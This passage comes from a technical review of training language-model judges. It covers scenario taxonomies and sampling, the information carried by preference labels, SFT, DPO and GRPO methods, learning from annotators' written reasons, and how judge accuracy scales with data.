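| Auto-J | 58 | 3,436 | 59 |
| EasyJudge | 50 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Themis | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |

Suppose a builder spreads 3,000 comparisons evenly across scenarios, and each scenario has its own standard that decides 5% of its comparisons, such as whether a translation keeps the original's level of formality. The table shows the expected number of training examples of that standard and the chance of having none, which is 0.95ⁿ for n comparisons in a scenario. The last column gives the standard error of an accuracy near 70% measured on a test set of the same size.

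| Scenarios | Comparisons in each | Expected examples of the standard | Chance of no example | Standard error in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 15 | almost 0% | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 30 | 1.5 | 21% | 8.4 points |

With 100 scenarios, the judge would probably miss about a fifth of these special standards completely, and the builder could hardly tell from a test of that size which scenarios were affected.

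The calculation underestimates how much data a judge has for learning standards that scenarios share. A judge can learn to penalize factual errors from all 3,000 comparisons, however finely the builder divides them. Dividing a scenario does not remove data either. A judge can learn at least as much from thirty comparisons about business emails and thirty about personal emails as from the same sixty grouped as emails, provided the criteria for both types are sound.

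A long list of scenarios means that builders have to write more criteria, the classifier has more chances to make mistakes, and rare scenarios need generated requests. But it also helps builders notice what is missing from their data. If all programming requests fell under one broad scenario, for example, its 300 comparisons could all be about writing new code and none about repairing it, and builders would not see the gap from the count.

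### Balanced sampling or real use

After listing the scenarios, builders must decide how many comparisons to give each one. They can give every scenario the same number or allocate comparisons in proportion to real use. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing accounts for 33.17% of conversations in its sample and technical help for 8.97%. A proportional set of 3,000 comparisons would therefore include 995 for writing and 269 for technical help, with the 269 split among all the technical help scenarios.

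Real use also varies by country and platform. Practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the Australian conversations but 28.8% in the study's global comparison, so matching those shares would require 442 or 864 comparisons in that category. Platforms differ even more. In *ShareChat* (2025), requests for information make up 63.3% of the total on Perplexity, a search service, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. On Claude, 25.5% of requests are classed as "other" or "unknown", so a builder who followed Claude's traffic would not know what to collect for a quarter of the set.

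A simple model suggests a compromise. Let wᵢ be a scenario's share of real use and nᵢ its number of comparisons, and suppose that the judge's error rate in that scenario is c·nᵢ^(−β), so that each added comparison helps less than the one before. For a fixed total, the average error in use, Σ wᵢ·c·nᵢ^(−β), is lowest when

nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(1+β))

The best exponent lies between 0, which gives balanced sampling, and 1, which gives proportional sampling. With β = ½, writing should get about 2.4 times as many comparisons as technical help, although it has 3.7 times as many requests. The model assumes that all scenarios are equally hard and that the judge learns nothing about one from another. It also minimizes the average error, so a builder who wants to keep the judge from doing badly on any scenario should stay closer to balanced sampling.

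In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) balanced their public judging data by dropping items from large categories and repeating items from small ones, which gives the small categories more weight but no new examples. They balanced the data because doing so had helped them train general models, but they did not test it separately for judges.

Vu and colleagues sampled from each dataset in proportion to its size, with a cap of 65,536 examples per task. The resulting mix is neither balanced across tasks nor matched to real use, since a dataset's size mostly reflects what earlier researchers could afford to collect. For another version of FLAMe, they trained briefly on each task, measured the change in RewardBench scores, and gave more weight to tasks that raised them. This makes sense when builders know what the judge will be used for, but Vu and colleagues used RewardBench both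 to set the weights and to test the result.

### How tests divide the same ground

Benchmark builders also need taxonomies, which often differ from those used in training. RMB, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 49 scenarios. Of these, 37 concern helpfulness and fall under 12 broader tasks adapted from a list by OpenAI researchers. The other 12 scenarios concern harmful requests, such as those about weapons, hate or self-harm. Most requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and at least one person checked each request's category.

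Cao and colleagues derived the categories from the data for the part of their benchmark, JudgerBench, that uses human votes. An algorithm sorted requests from two public voting sites into 50 clusters, and a language model named the clusters. The researchers kept the top ten names and had the model assign each request to one of them. The table compares the resulting categories with Themis's training scenarios.

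| Kind of request | Themis (training) | RMB (test) | JudgerBench, human votes (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | own category | own category | own category |
| Role-play | own category | own category | own category |
| Mathematics | own category | no separate category | own category |
| Translation | own category | own category | no separate category |
| Summarization | part of two scenarios | own category | no separate category |
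| Classification | missing | own category | no separate category |
| Teasers | no separate category | no separate category | own category |
| Harmful requests | no separate category | 12 scenarios | no separate category |

The largest mismatch is in safety. Themis treats harmlessness as a criterion within ordinary scenarios, and neither Auto-J's eight groups nor EasyJudge's nine include one for harmful requests. A single harmlessness criterion does not distinguish between kinds of harm, even though the right response depends on the kind. Zhou and colleagues argue that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for care.

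Clustering can find categories that a topic list lacks, such as teasers, which are apparently riddles and trick questions. Cao and colleagues sorted their public training data with a different list, whose 33 topics include pet care, travel and legal advice but not teasers. On English teasers, GPT-4o agreed with the human votes 82% of the time and their largest judge 66%. If the categories are about equal in size, each has only about 75 English items, so smaller gaps than this one could easily be due to chance.

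Another weakness of the list of 33 topics is that balancing by topic does not ensure that a judge gets enough examples of each kind of task. A poem about a dog and advice on a dog's diet both belong under pet care, but they need different criteria.

Some popular tests are narrower than any of these lists. *RM-R1* (2025) counts only 129 chat requests among the 1,327 in RM-Bench, so a high average there is little evidence of how well a judge assesses emails or travel plans.

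### What no list settles

Many requests belong to several categories. A user may paste a French report and ask for an English summary in the style of a pirate, which is translation, summarization and role-play. To handle such cases, RMB's classification prompt lists the categories in order of difficulty. RMB's definitions also overlap, since rewriting and generation have the same two subcategories, creative writing and professional content.

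Conversations can also move from one scenario to another. RMB excludes conversations of five turns or more. Themis's generated requests stand alone, but Alibaba Cloud uses Themis on longer dialogues. Themis was right in 71.8% of 397 comparisons from that service, against 76.6% for GPT-4. Hu and colleagues do not say how Themis picks a scenario when the subject changes partway through a conversation.

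Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, fit these lists even less well, and Li and Sun left them to future work. Xu and colleagues tested judges on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask a question or decline. Two judges from *RM-R1* had consistent accuracies of 19.9% and 23.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The smaller FARE judge scored 80.3%, ahead of GPT-5 at 75.8%. FARE's training data included preference pairs from When2Call, so its score shows the benefit of training on this kind of task, not an ability to judge unfamiliar ones.

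Most of the lists barely cover language. RMB and the requests that GPT-4 wrote for EasyJudge are in English apart from translation. JudgerBench has English and Chinese items, and all ten judges that Cao and colleagues tested scored lower in Chinese than in English on code but higher on humanities. The cause is unclear because the items and voters differed between the languages, but a result for a scenario in one language may not hold in another. Covering ten scenarios in two languages would also reduce the 300 comparisons per scenario to 150 per language.

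Needs also vary between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal use in Pakistan included Urdu–English translation and religious questions, while self-reflection stood out in Brazil. Believers of different faiths would write different criteria for a scenario about religious questions.

Existing criteria mostly reflect the views of the researchers and of the models that helped them. Themis's test is not an independent check on them, because the human graders received the same criteria as the judge. JudgerBenchV2, a later benchmark from *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), has its own standards for each of its ten scenarios. It takes the majority verdict of three language models as the correct label, so a judge can score well by sharing those models' preferences.

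*LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist on which people who use language model judges record what counts as desirable behaviour, who the evaluation is for and how the task affects different groups. Users of Themis raised a similar issue when they asked, among their first requests, for a way to replace its criteria with their own. Hu and colleagues retrained the judge on reworded and randomly reduced lists of criteria so that it could accept users' criteria.

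## What can a judge learn from one labelled comparison?

A label on a comparison answers one question: which response is better? If both responses are equally likely to win and the label is always right, the answer carries one bit of information, the most that a two-way label can carry. A label that is sometimes wrong carries less. If it is right with probability q and its errors are random, it carries

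1 + q·log₂ q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits. The last column of the table shows how many such labels it takes, at the very least, to convey as much as one clean label.

| Chance that the label is right | Information | Labels equal to one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 34 |

Allowing ties slightly increases the information a label can carry. With Auto-J's mix of wins and ties, a clean label carries up to 1.3 bits, so Auto-J's 3,436 labels hold at most about 560 bytes, roughly the size of a 90-word paragraph. The swapped copies add no information because each copy's label follows from the original's.

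One labelled comparison gives at most one bit of information. It can only help select among standards the model learned in earlier training, because one bit is too little to teach it what a good email or a correct proof looks like. Choosing one standard out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If each label ruled out as many of the remaining standards as possible, that would take 10 clean labels, or 53 labels that are right 75% of the time, but real labels are far less efficient.

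How much information a label adds also depends on the probability that the judge already gave the labelled winner. If that probability was 95%, the label adds only 0.07 bits (−log₂ 0.95). If it was 5%, the label adds 4.3 bits. The comparisons that a judge gets wrong are therefore the most informative, if their labels are right. Training methods differ in how well they use these comparisons, and some cannot use them at all.

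### Imitating a teacher's critique

SFT on a critique gives the judge far more text than the label does, but the additional information is about the teacher. The loss is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request with its two responses and yₜ is the critique's t-th token, a word or part of a word. Every token counts equally. Suppose a critique has 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, or 150 in total. If the judge goes from guessing the verdict to giving the right one a 90% chance, the loss falls by only 0.59, less than 0.4% of the total. The judge can save much more by learning how the teacher opens a critique, which criteria it names and how long it writes.

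*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two critiques that have almost identical wording but opposite verdicts. In the first, the stated reason for preferring answer 2 is that answer 1 contains logical errors. The second is the same with the answers swapped. A judge can learn to imitate both critiques without learning to find the errors.

A good critique can still teach a judge something that the label omits. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, had a panel of models discuss comparisons from Chatbot Arena and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the transcripts. One request asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both responses answer 16 hours. One panelist prefers the response with the clearer explanation, but another points out that shirts dry side by side, so the answer is still four hours.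 The panel settles on a tie. That label could also describe two good answers, but the discussion shows that both are wrong.

A judge trained on a teacher model's critiques can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its insights. Qian and colleagues kept only transcripts whose verdict matched the human label, which left about 8,500 of 20,000 comparisons. *RM-R1* tried to keep the comparisons its teacher got wrong. About a quarter of the critiques it collected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat comparisons. *RM-R1* gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty critique with the right answer and had it write a corrected version. This keeps the informative comparisons in the training set, but because o3 was given the answer, some of its critiques may justify the label without giving the real reason for it.

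In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the kinds of request on which SFT helps least. Across the five categories of PandaLM's test set, SFT improved a judge less in categories where more of the comparisons required reasoning. Five categories are too few to establish a trend, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in six.

### Learning from right and wrong critiques

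Ye and colleagues did without a teacher. Their judge, Con-J, starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and learns from its own critiques:

1. The model judges each comparison eight times. Random sampling makes the critiques differ.
2. The researchers sort the critiques by whether the verdict matches the label.
3. They pair correct critiques with incorrect ones, up to four pairs per comparison, and train the model on these pairs with DPO.

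The label thus does the work that a teacher's critique does in SFT. Let j⁺ be a critique with the right verdict and j⁻ one with the wrong verdict, both written for the same comparison. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( η·[ log(π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺)) − log(π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻)) ] ) − α·log π(j⁺)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first part is DPO, and the last is a small SFT term. The constant η controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the original model.

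At the start, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If η = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the correct critique by 3 and lowered that of the incorrect one by 2, the difference is 5 and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. If the changes were reversed, the loss would be 0.97. Phrases that appear in both critiques largely cancel out, so the loss falls most when the model changes the probability of whatever distinguishes the correct critique from the incorrect one.

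A known weakness of DPO is that the difference can grow even while both critiques become less likely. The SFT term counteracts this by rewarding the correct critique directly. Ye and colleagues set its weight, α, to one millionth. With η = 0.1, DPO initially pushes up the log-probability of the correct critique with a weight of 0.05, which is about 50,000 times larger. The SFT term can therefore hardly have mattered. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) gave the SFT term full weight in a similar method. Removing the term lowered their RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 81.2% with one base model and from 83.3% to 82.5% with another.

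Sometimes all eight critiques have the same verdict, so there are no two opposing critiques to pair. Ye and colleagues then tell the model which response is better and ask for a critique that supports this choice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, which always produces a pair. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model to write an argument for a given verdict.

The table shows accuracy on three private datasets. The training data were large, with about 120,000 comparisons for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code.

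| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on its own correct critiques | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

SFT on correct critiques barely helped. The model could already write those critiques, and SFT never showed it which of its arguments were wrong. The hints account for a large part of the remaining gain, 11 points on text creation and 8 on mathematics. They help because they let the model learn from comparisons it would otherwise always get wrong.

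Con-J and the scalar reward model started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons. Con-J did significantly better only on text creation, by three points. On mathematics and code, the scalar model, which gives each response a single number, learned about as much from the labels as Con-J, which writes a full critique.

### Rewarding the right verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge also writes its own critiques, but it keeps writing new ones as it improves. Con-J's pairs come from the model before training, so they can go out of date.

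Most reasoning judges, which work through a comparison at length before giving a verdict, use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge evaluates the same comparison G times, and each output receives a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. GRPO then computes each output's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose six of eight outputs have the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. Training makes every token of the correct outputs a little more likely and every token of the wrong outputs less likely, and each wrong output gets three times as much weight as each correct one. If only one output is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, so a rare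 correct output has a large effect.

To keep each update small, GRPO limits how much it can gain from one token. If ρ is the token's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, the token contributes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

to the quantity that training maximizes. With RM-R1's setting of ε = 0.2, the incentive to make a token of a correct output likelier stops once its probability has risen by 20%. A further penalty discourages the judge from drifting far from the model it started as.

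The judge learns nothing when all eight outputs have the same reward. The mean is then 1 if all are correct or 0 if all are wrong, so every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is zero.

All eight outputs agree more often as the judge improves. If each output is independently correct with probability p, the chance that they all agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

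| Chance that one output is correct | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A judge can learn little more from comparisons it always gets right. The comparisons it always gets wrong have the most informative labels in the dataset. SFT on a teacher's critique can use them, and so can Con-J with its hints, but reinforcement learning can use such a comparison only once the judge happens to get it right.

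The reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning behind a verdict was sound. With two options, a guess earns the full reward half the time, and training then makes the tokens of a worthless critique more likely. Wrong labels do more damage. In the example with six correct outputs, a wrong label would give the two bad critiques an advantage of 1.73 each and the six good ones −0.58 each.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of noisy data by dividing HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, into four groups by estimated quality. On the two better groups, a scalar reward model matched or beat their reasoning judge. On the two worse groups, the scalar model's accuracy sometimes fell below chance, while the reasoning judge's stayed fairly stable. The below-chance accuracy suggests that many labels in those groups were reversed and that the scalar model learned the reversed preferences.

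### What reinforcement learning gained

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison with DPO. It trained judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 generated comparisons that had been used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with DPO. J1's only training signal was a reward of 1 for the right verdict, without teacher critiques.

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
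|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.0% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.1% | 73.4% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench (consistent accuracy) | 30.2% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |

The gains are large for the small judge and modest for the large one. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose between versions of their judge, so the results on JudgeBench and RM-Bench are better evidence.

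One version of J1 used the same labels but was rewarded only if it picked the right response in both orders, which lowers the chance of rewarding a pure guess from 50% to 25%. On a set of checkable questions, the share that the 8B judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order stayed between 58% and 59%. The judge got no better at telling which response was right, but its correct verdicts depended less on the order.

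Another version graded each response separately and earned a reward when it gave the labelled winner the higher grade. Pairwise labels can therefore train a judge to grade single responses without anyone supplying example grades. This version reached 53.8% consistent accuracy on the same questions, although it gave both responses the same grade in 9.4% of cases.

Differences of two or three points between judges trained with different rewards may be chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench. But replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1 doesn't change any GRPO advantage, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The two versions should therefore have learned the same thing, apart from any effect of how outputs without a readable verdict were scored.

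Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT by training a judge with each method on JudgeLM's training items, in which GPT-4 had scored each response. The table shows the judges' agreement with the labels of two test sets.

| Judge | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0% | 73.6% |
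| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Reinforcement learning did little to improve agreement with GPT-4 but raised agreement with people by five to seven points. One would expect this if SFT also copies the teacher's habits, which help only on a test the teacher labelled.

The advantage did not extend to every test. Qian and colleagues ran the 7B JudgeLRM on four other benchmarks and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. JudgeLRM scored lower on three of them and less than a point higher on the fourth. On RewardBench, it scored 76.3% and Qwen scored 78.8%.

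If the labels record more than which response won, the reward can use that information too. Chen and colleagues also rewarded their judge for coming close to GPT-4's scores and for separating the two responses by a wide enough margin. Removing these additional rewards lowered the 7B judge's agreement with people from 78.3% to 75.8%. Huang and colleagues had less success with labels that also record how much better the winner is. Rewarding the judge for predicting this difference raised a 32B model's RewardBench accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered an 8B model's from 84.1% to 81.3%.

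RM-R1 and Think-J both begin with SFT on a teacher's critiques, partly so that the judge gets some comparisons right when reinforcement learning starts. RM-R1 uses about 8,700 critiques and Think-J only 707. RM-R1's prompt also asks the judge to classify each request. For a chat request, the judge writes weighted criteria, and for a reasoning problem, it first solves the problem itself. RM-R1's 32B starting model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, adding the detailed prompt raised it to 90.8%, and adding the teacher's critiques raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore supplied about two thirds of the gain, although *RM-R1* calls it insufficient.

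The critiques changed what the judge gave weight to. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response lists eleven symptoms, some not typical of the disease, and the other gives a shorter, more accurate list with explanations. A judge trained without the teacher's critiques praised the longer list as comprehensive and chose it. RM-R1, which was trained with them, gave accuracy the greatest weight and chose the other response. A reward of −1 would mark the first judge's verdict as wrong, but it wouldn't show that the judge should have put accuracy ahead of length.

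### Learning from a written reason

People who label comparisons can often say why they prefer a response. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such reasons to train judges. The data came from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset in which annotators explain each preference in one or two sentences.

The method needs no stronger model. The judge first writes a critique and verdict without seeing the annotator's reason. A slightly older copy of the same judge, which does see the reason, then acts as the teacher. It does not write a new critique. Instead, it goes through the judge's own text and gives, at every position, its probabilities for the next token. Training moves the judge's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing the average over positions of

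KL(judge ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v)·log( p(v)/q(v) )

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the judge and the teacher give to token v. This difference is zero where the reason changes nothing and large where it matters. A reward for the verdict gives every token of an output the same credit, but here the feedback is specific to each position.

Much of the difference between judge and teacher occurs where the judge chooses its criteria. Hong and colleagues analyzed 102 outputs and found that the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference.

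They then asked which positions were worth learning from. At each position, they calculated the entropy shift, which is the entropy of the judge's probabilities minus that of the teacher's. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. The shift is positive where the annotator's reason makes the model more certain and negative where it makes the model less certain.

In one example with a positive shift, the annotator had called a response "difficult to read". The judge spread its probability over several criteria, but the teacher gave "Readability" almost 100%. In an example with a negative shift, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 83% as the next criterion for assessing a story. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives that included "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

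Suppose the judge gives three criteria probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropies are 0.92 and 1.57 bits, so the shift is 0.92 − 1.57 = −0.65 bits. Hong and colleagues keep positions like this one, training only on the 30% of positions in each output with the lowest shifts. Their explanation is that the judge memorizes a single word when the teacher puts most of its probability there, but sees several criteria that fit the reason when the teacher spreads its probability among them.

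The table gives results for a 30B model. The baseline is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation and uses only the labels. RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench.

| Training | Chat (RM-Bench) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
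| Written reasons, all positions | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Written reasons, selected positions | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Written reasons helped most where it is hard to choose what to judge by. Reinforcement learning remained ahead in mathematics, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. Without selecting positions, the gains and losses canceled out overall. With a 4B model, the average rose from 76.1% to 77.7% with all positions and to 79.0% with the selected ones.

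The evidence for the selection rule is good in the larger model. Reversing the rule, so that it kept the 30% of positions with the highest shifts, gave an average of 79.2%, and keeping random positions gave 79.6%. In the 4B model, reversing the rule lowered the average by only 0.7 points. The explanation about memorizing words is less certain. Judges trained with the selection used a wider range of criteria, but this does not show that the wider range caused the higher accuracy.

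The judge also picked better creative writing when it had learned from written reasons. Hong and colleagues had each judge choose the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference responses. The winners beat the references 55.6% of the time when the judge had learned from verdicts alone, 61.2% when it had learned from written reasons at all positions, and 63.2% when it had learned from them at selected positions.

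These gains come partly from better use of each comparison and partly from extra information, since the baseline never saw the annotators' reasons. Longer feedback was no better. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria for each comparison that were almost eight times as long as the annotators' reasons, but the 4B judge averaged 77.7% with those criteria and 79.0% with the reasons. A builder who already pays people to compare responses may therefore get good value from also asking them for a one-sentence reason.

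### Do critiques make verdicts more accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether writing a critique improves the verdict or only makes it easier to understand. Auto-J scored the same when Li and colleagues trained it to give only verdicts. Ye and colleagues found that Con-J also did about as well without critiques on ordinary test data. They suggest that the responses being judged often contain their own reasoning, which leaves less for the judge to work out. Critiques did help when the researchers deliberately biased the training data.

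By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested prompted judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found them about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench when they reasoned first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most prompted judges became less consistent when they gave no explanation before the verdict, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved on hard comparisons.

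*RM-R1* has one of the fairer tests of whether trained judges learn more from critiques than from verdicts alone, because it used the same set of about 9,000 comparisons for both. The judge trained on critiques averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks, and the one trained on verdicts alone averaged 76.6%. Most of the difference came from RMB, the benchmark with 49 scenarios, where the scores were 72.0% and 66.9%. On RewardBench they were 89.0% and 88.8%. However, the critiques came from stronger models, so the judge trained on them also had more information to learn from.

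Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with two base models and two datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and data | SFT, verdict only | SFT with critiques | Scalar reward model | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 72.2% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 74.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
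| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 85.3% |

With SFT, critiques helped twice, hurt once and made no difference once. The largest gain, 20 points, is weak evidence that critiques help, because the verdict-only judge had dropped far below the untrained model's 68.8% and its training had probably failed. Think-J, which learned from right and wrong critiques, did best in every row, though its lead is somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues report the better of its two training methods. It beat the scalar reward model by 0.2 to 8 points.

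The training method explains part of this disagreement. SFT trains the judge to imitate the teacher's critiques, whether or not they lead to the right verdict. DPO and reinforcement learning favor critiques that end in the right verdict, so they push the judge toward useful ones. No one has yet trained a judge by reinforcement learning with and without critiques on the same comparisons, so the benefit of the critique is hard to separate from the benefit of the method.

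Longer critiques are not reliably better. Chen and colleagues gave their judge a small reward for longer reasoning, and its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell by almost four points. Huang and colleagues got better results after cutting the teacher's long reasoning and keeping only its closing explanation. In *RM-R1*, by contrast, a larger token budget raised accuracy. For calculations, a judge may need tools rather than more text. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that learns to write and run code while it evaluates.

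A poor critique can also mislead the judge that writes it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompted judges to grade responses against criteria, then trained other models on the grades. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings, and giving the critique first produced it in only three. The advantage of giving the verdict first was clearest with a weak judge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its inaccurate critiques may have made its verdicts worse. A critique written after the verdict cannot affect it, so any gain over giving no critique must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

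Even an accurate judge may give the wrong reasons. As Con-J trained on more pairs, GPT-4o rated its critiques as more correct but less consistent with their verdicts. In one comparison, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for three days and have two days left to finish. The first response miscalculates 2,000 minus 1,050 as 1,400 and concludes that they must build 700 metres a day. The second gives the correct answer, 475. Con-J chose the second response, but its critique described the first as accurate and never mentioned the mistake. Training rewarded the correct verdict but did not require the critique to explain it.

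## How many comparisons are enough?

No fixed number of comparisons is enough for every judge. Researchers have reported good results with 800 training items and with 2.5 million. The first few thousand usually bring the largest gain. The gain from the rest depends on the base model, the training method, label quality and the test used.

### What 28 times more data bought

Zhu and colleagues published the clearest scaling curve. They trained three sizes of JudgeLM on 3,500 to 100,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4, then measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 on about 5,000 other comparisons.

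| Training comparisons | 7B judge | 13B judge | 33B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| 30,000 | 81.4% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% |

Before it was trained as a judge, JudgeLM's 13B chat model failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the test comparisons, so part of what it learned from the first 3,500 training comparisons was the output format. After that, each doubling of the data added about 1.6 points for the smallest judge and about 1 point for the other two, and all three were still improving at 100,000 comparisons.

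The disagreement with GPT-4 falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of comparisons. For the 7B judge, it drops from 24.1% to 16.3%, which gives

β = ln(24.1 / 16.3) / ln(100,000 / 3,500) ≈ 0.12

The other two judges have similar values of β, 0.09 and 0.12. With β = 0.12, doubling the data removes about 8% of the remaining disagreement, and halving the disagreement would take more than 300 times as much data.

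Using a larger model often helped more than adding comparisons. The 33B judge did better with 3,500 comparisons than the 7B judge did with 100,000. GPT-4's labels cost only about four cents each, so more data was affordable. But at a dollar per human label, going from 30,000 to 100,000 comparisons would cost $70,000 and gain the 7B judge 2.3 points, while switching to the 13B model with the original 30,000 would gain 3 points.

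### When more data did not help

Hu and colleagues found a very different pattern with Themis. Its full training set had 14,010 items: 6,404 graded single responses and 3,803 comparisons, each included in both orders. They had already seen that deleting data could help. An early version graded too many responses 4 because 56% of the grades in its training data were 4s. Removing many of the items graded 4 cut its average error from 1.07 to 0.91 grade points.

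To compare versions of the judge, the team had to weigh more than ten results, from three kinds of evaluation, two test sets and two metrics. They combined these into one score by rescaling each metric m as

(m − m_random) / (m_best − m_random)

and averaging the results. Random guessing then scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1. For example, one metric gives full credit for the right grade and a quarter for a grade that is one off. If all five grades were equally common, guessing would earn 0.28 on this metric, and a judge with 0.58 would get a rescaled score of (0.58 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.42.

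Hu and colleagues then trained judges on 800 items each, with different mixtures of scenarios. The best mixture had a combined score of 0.3959, while the full dataset, more than 17 times larger, scored 0.4005. But when the combined share of open questions, creative writing and reading comprehension fell from two thirds of the data to half, the score dropped from about 0.4 to 0.2. They call such effects unpredictable and say that it takes many trials to find a good mixture. They also chose the best mixture by its results on the test sets, so its score is probably a little too high.

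Keeping that mixture, they added more data. With randomly chosen items, the score peaked at 800. It kept rising to 3,200 items when they selected items by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a measure from earlier research:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

Here Q is the judge's input, A is GPT-4's critique and verdict, and L is the total loss for predicting A, with or without Q. Suppose the loss is 300 without the input. If it falls to 150 with the input, the IFD is 0.5, so the input makes the critique much easier to predict. If it falls only to 285, the IFD is 0.95, which may mean that the comparison is hard or that the critique has little to do with the responses. An IFD above 1 means that the input makes the critique harder to predict.

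The original method discards items with values above 1, then selects from the rest, starting with the highest values. Hu and colleagues discarded only items with values more than three standard deviations above the average for their scenario. With 3,200 items, this gave their best score, 0.4095.

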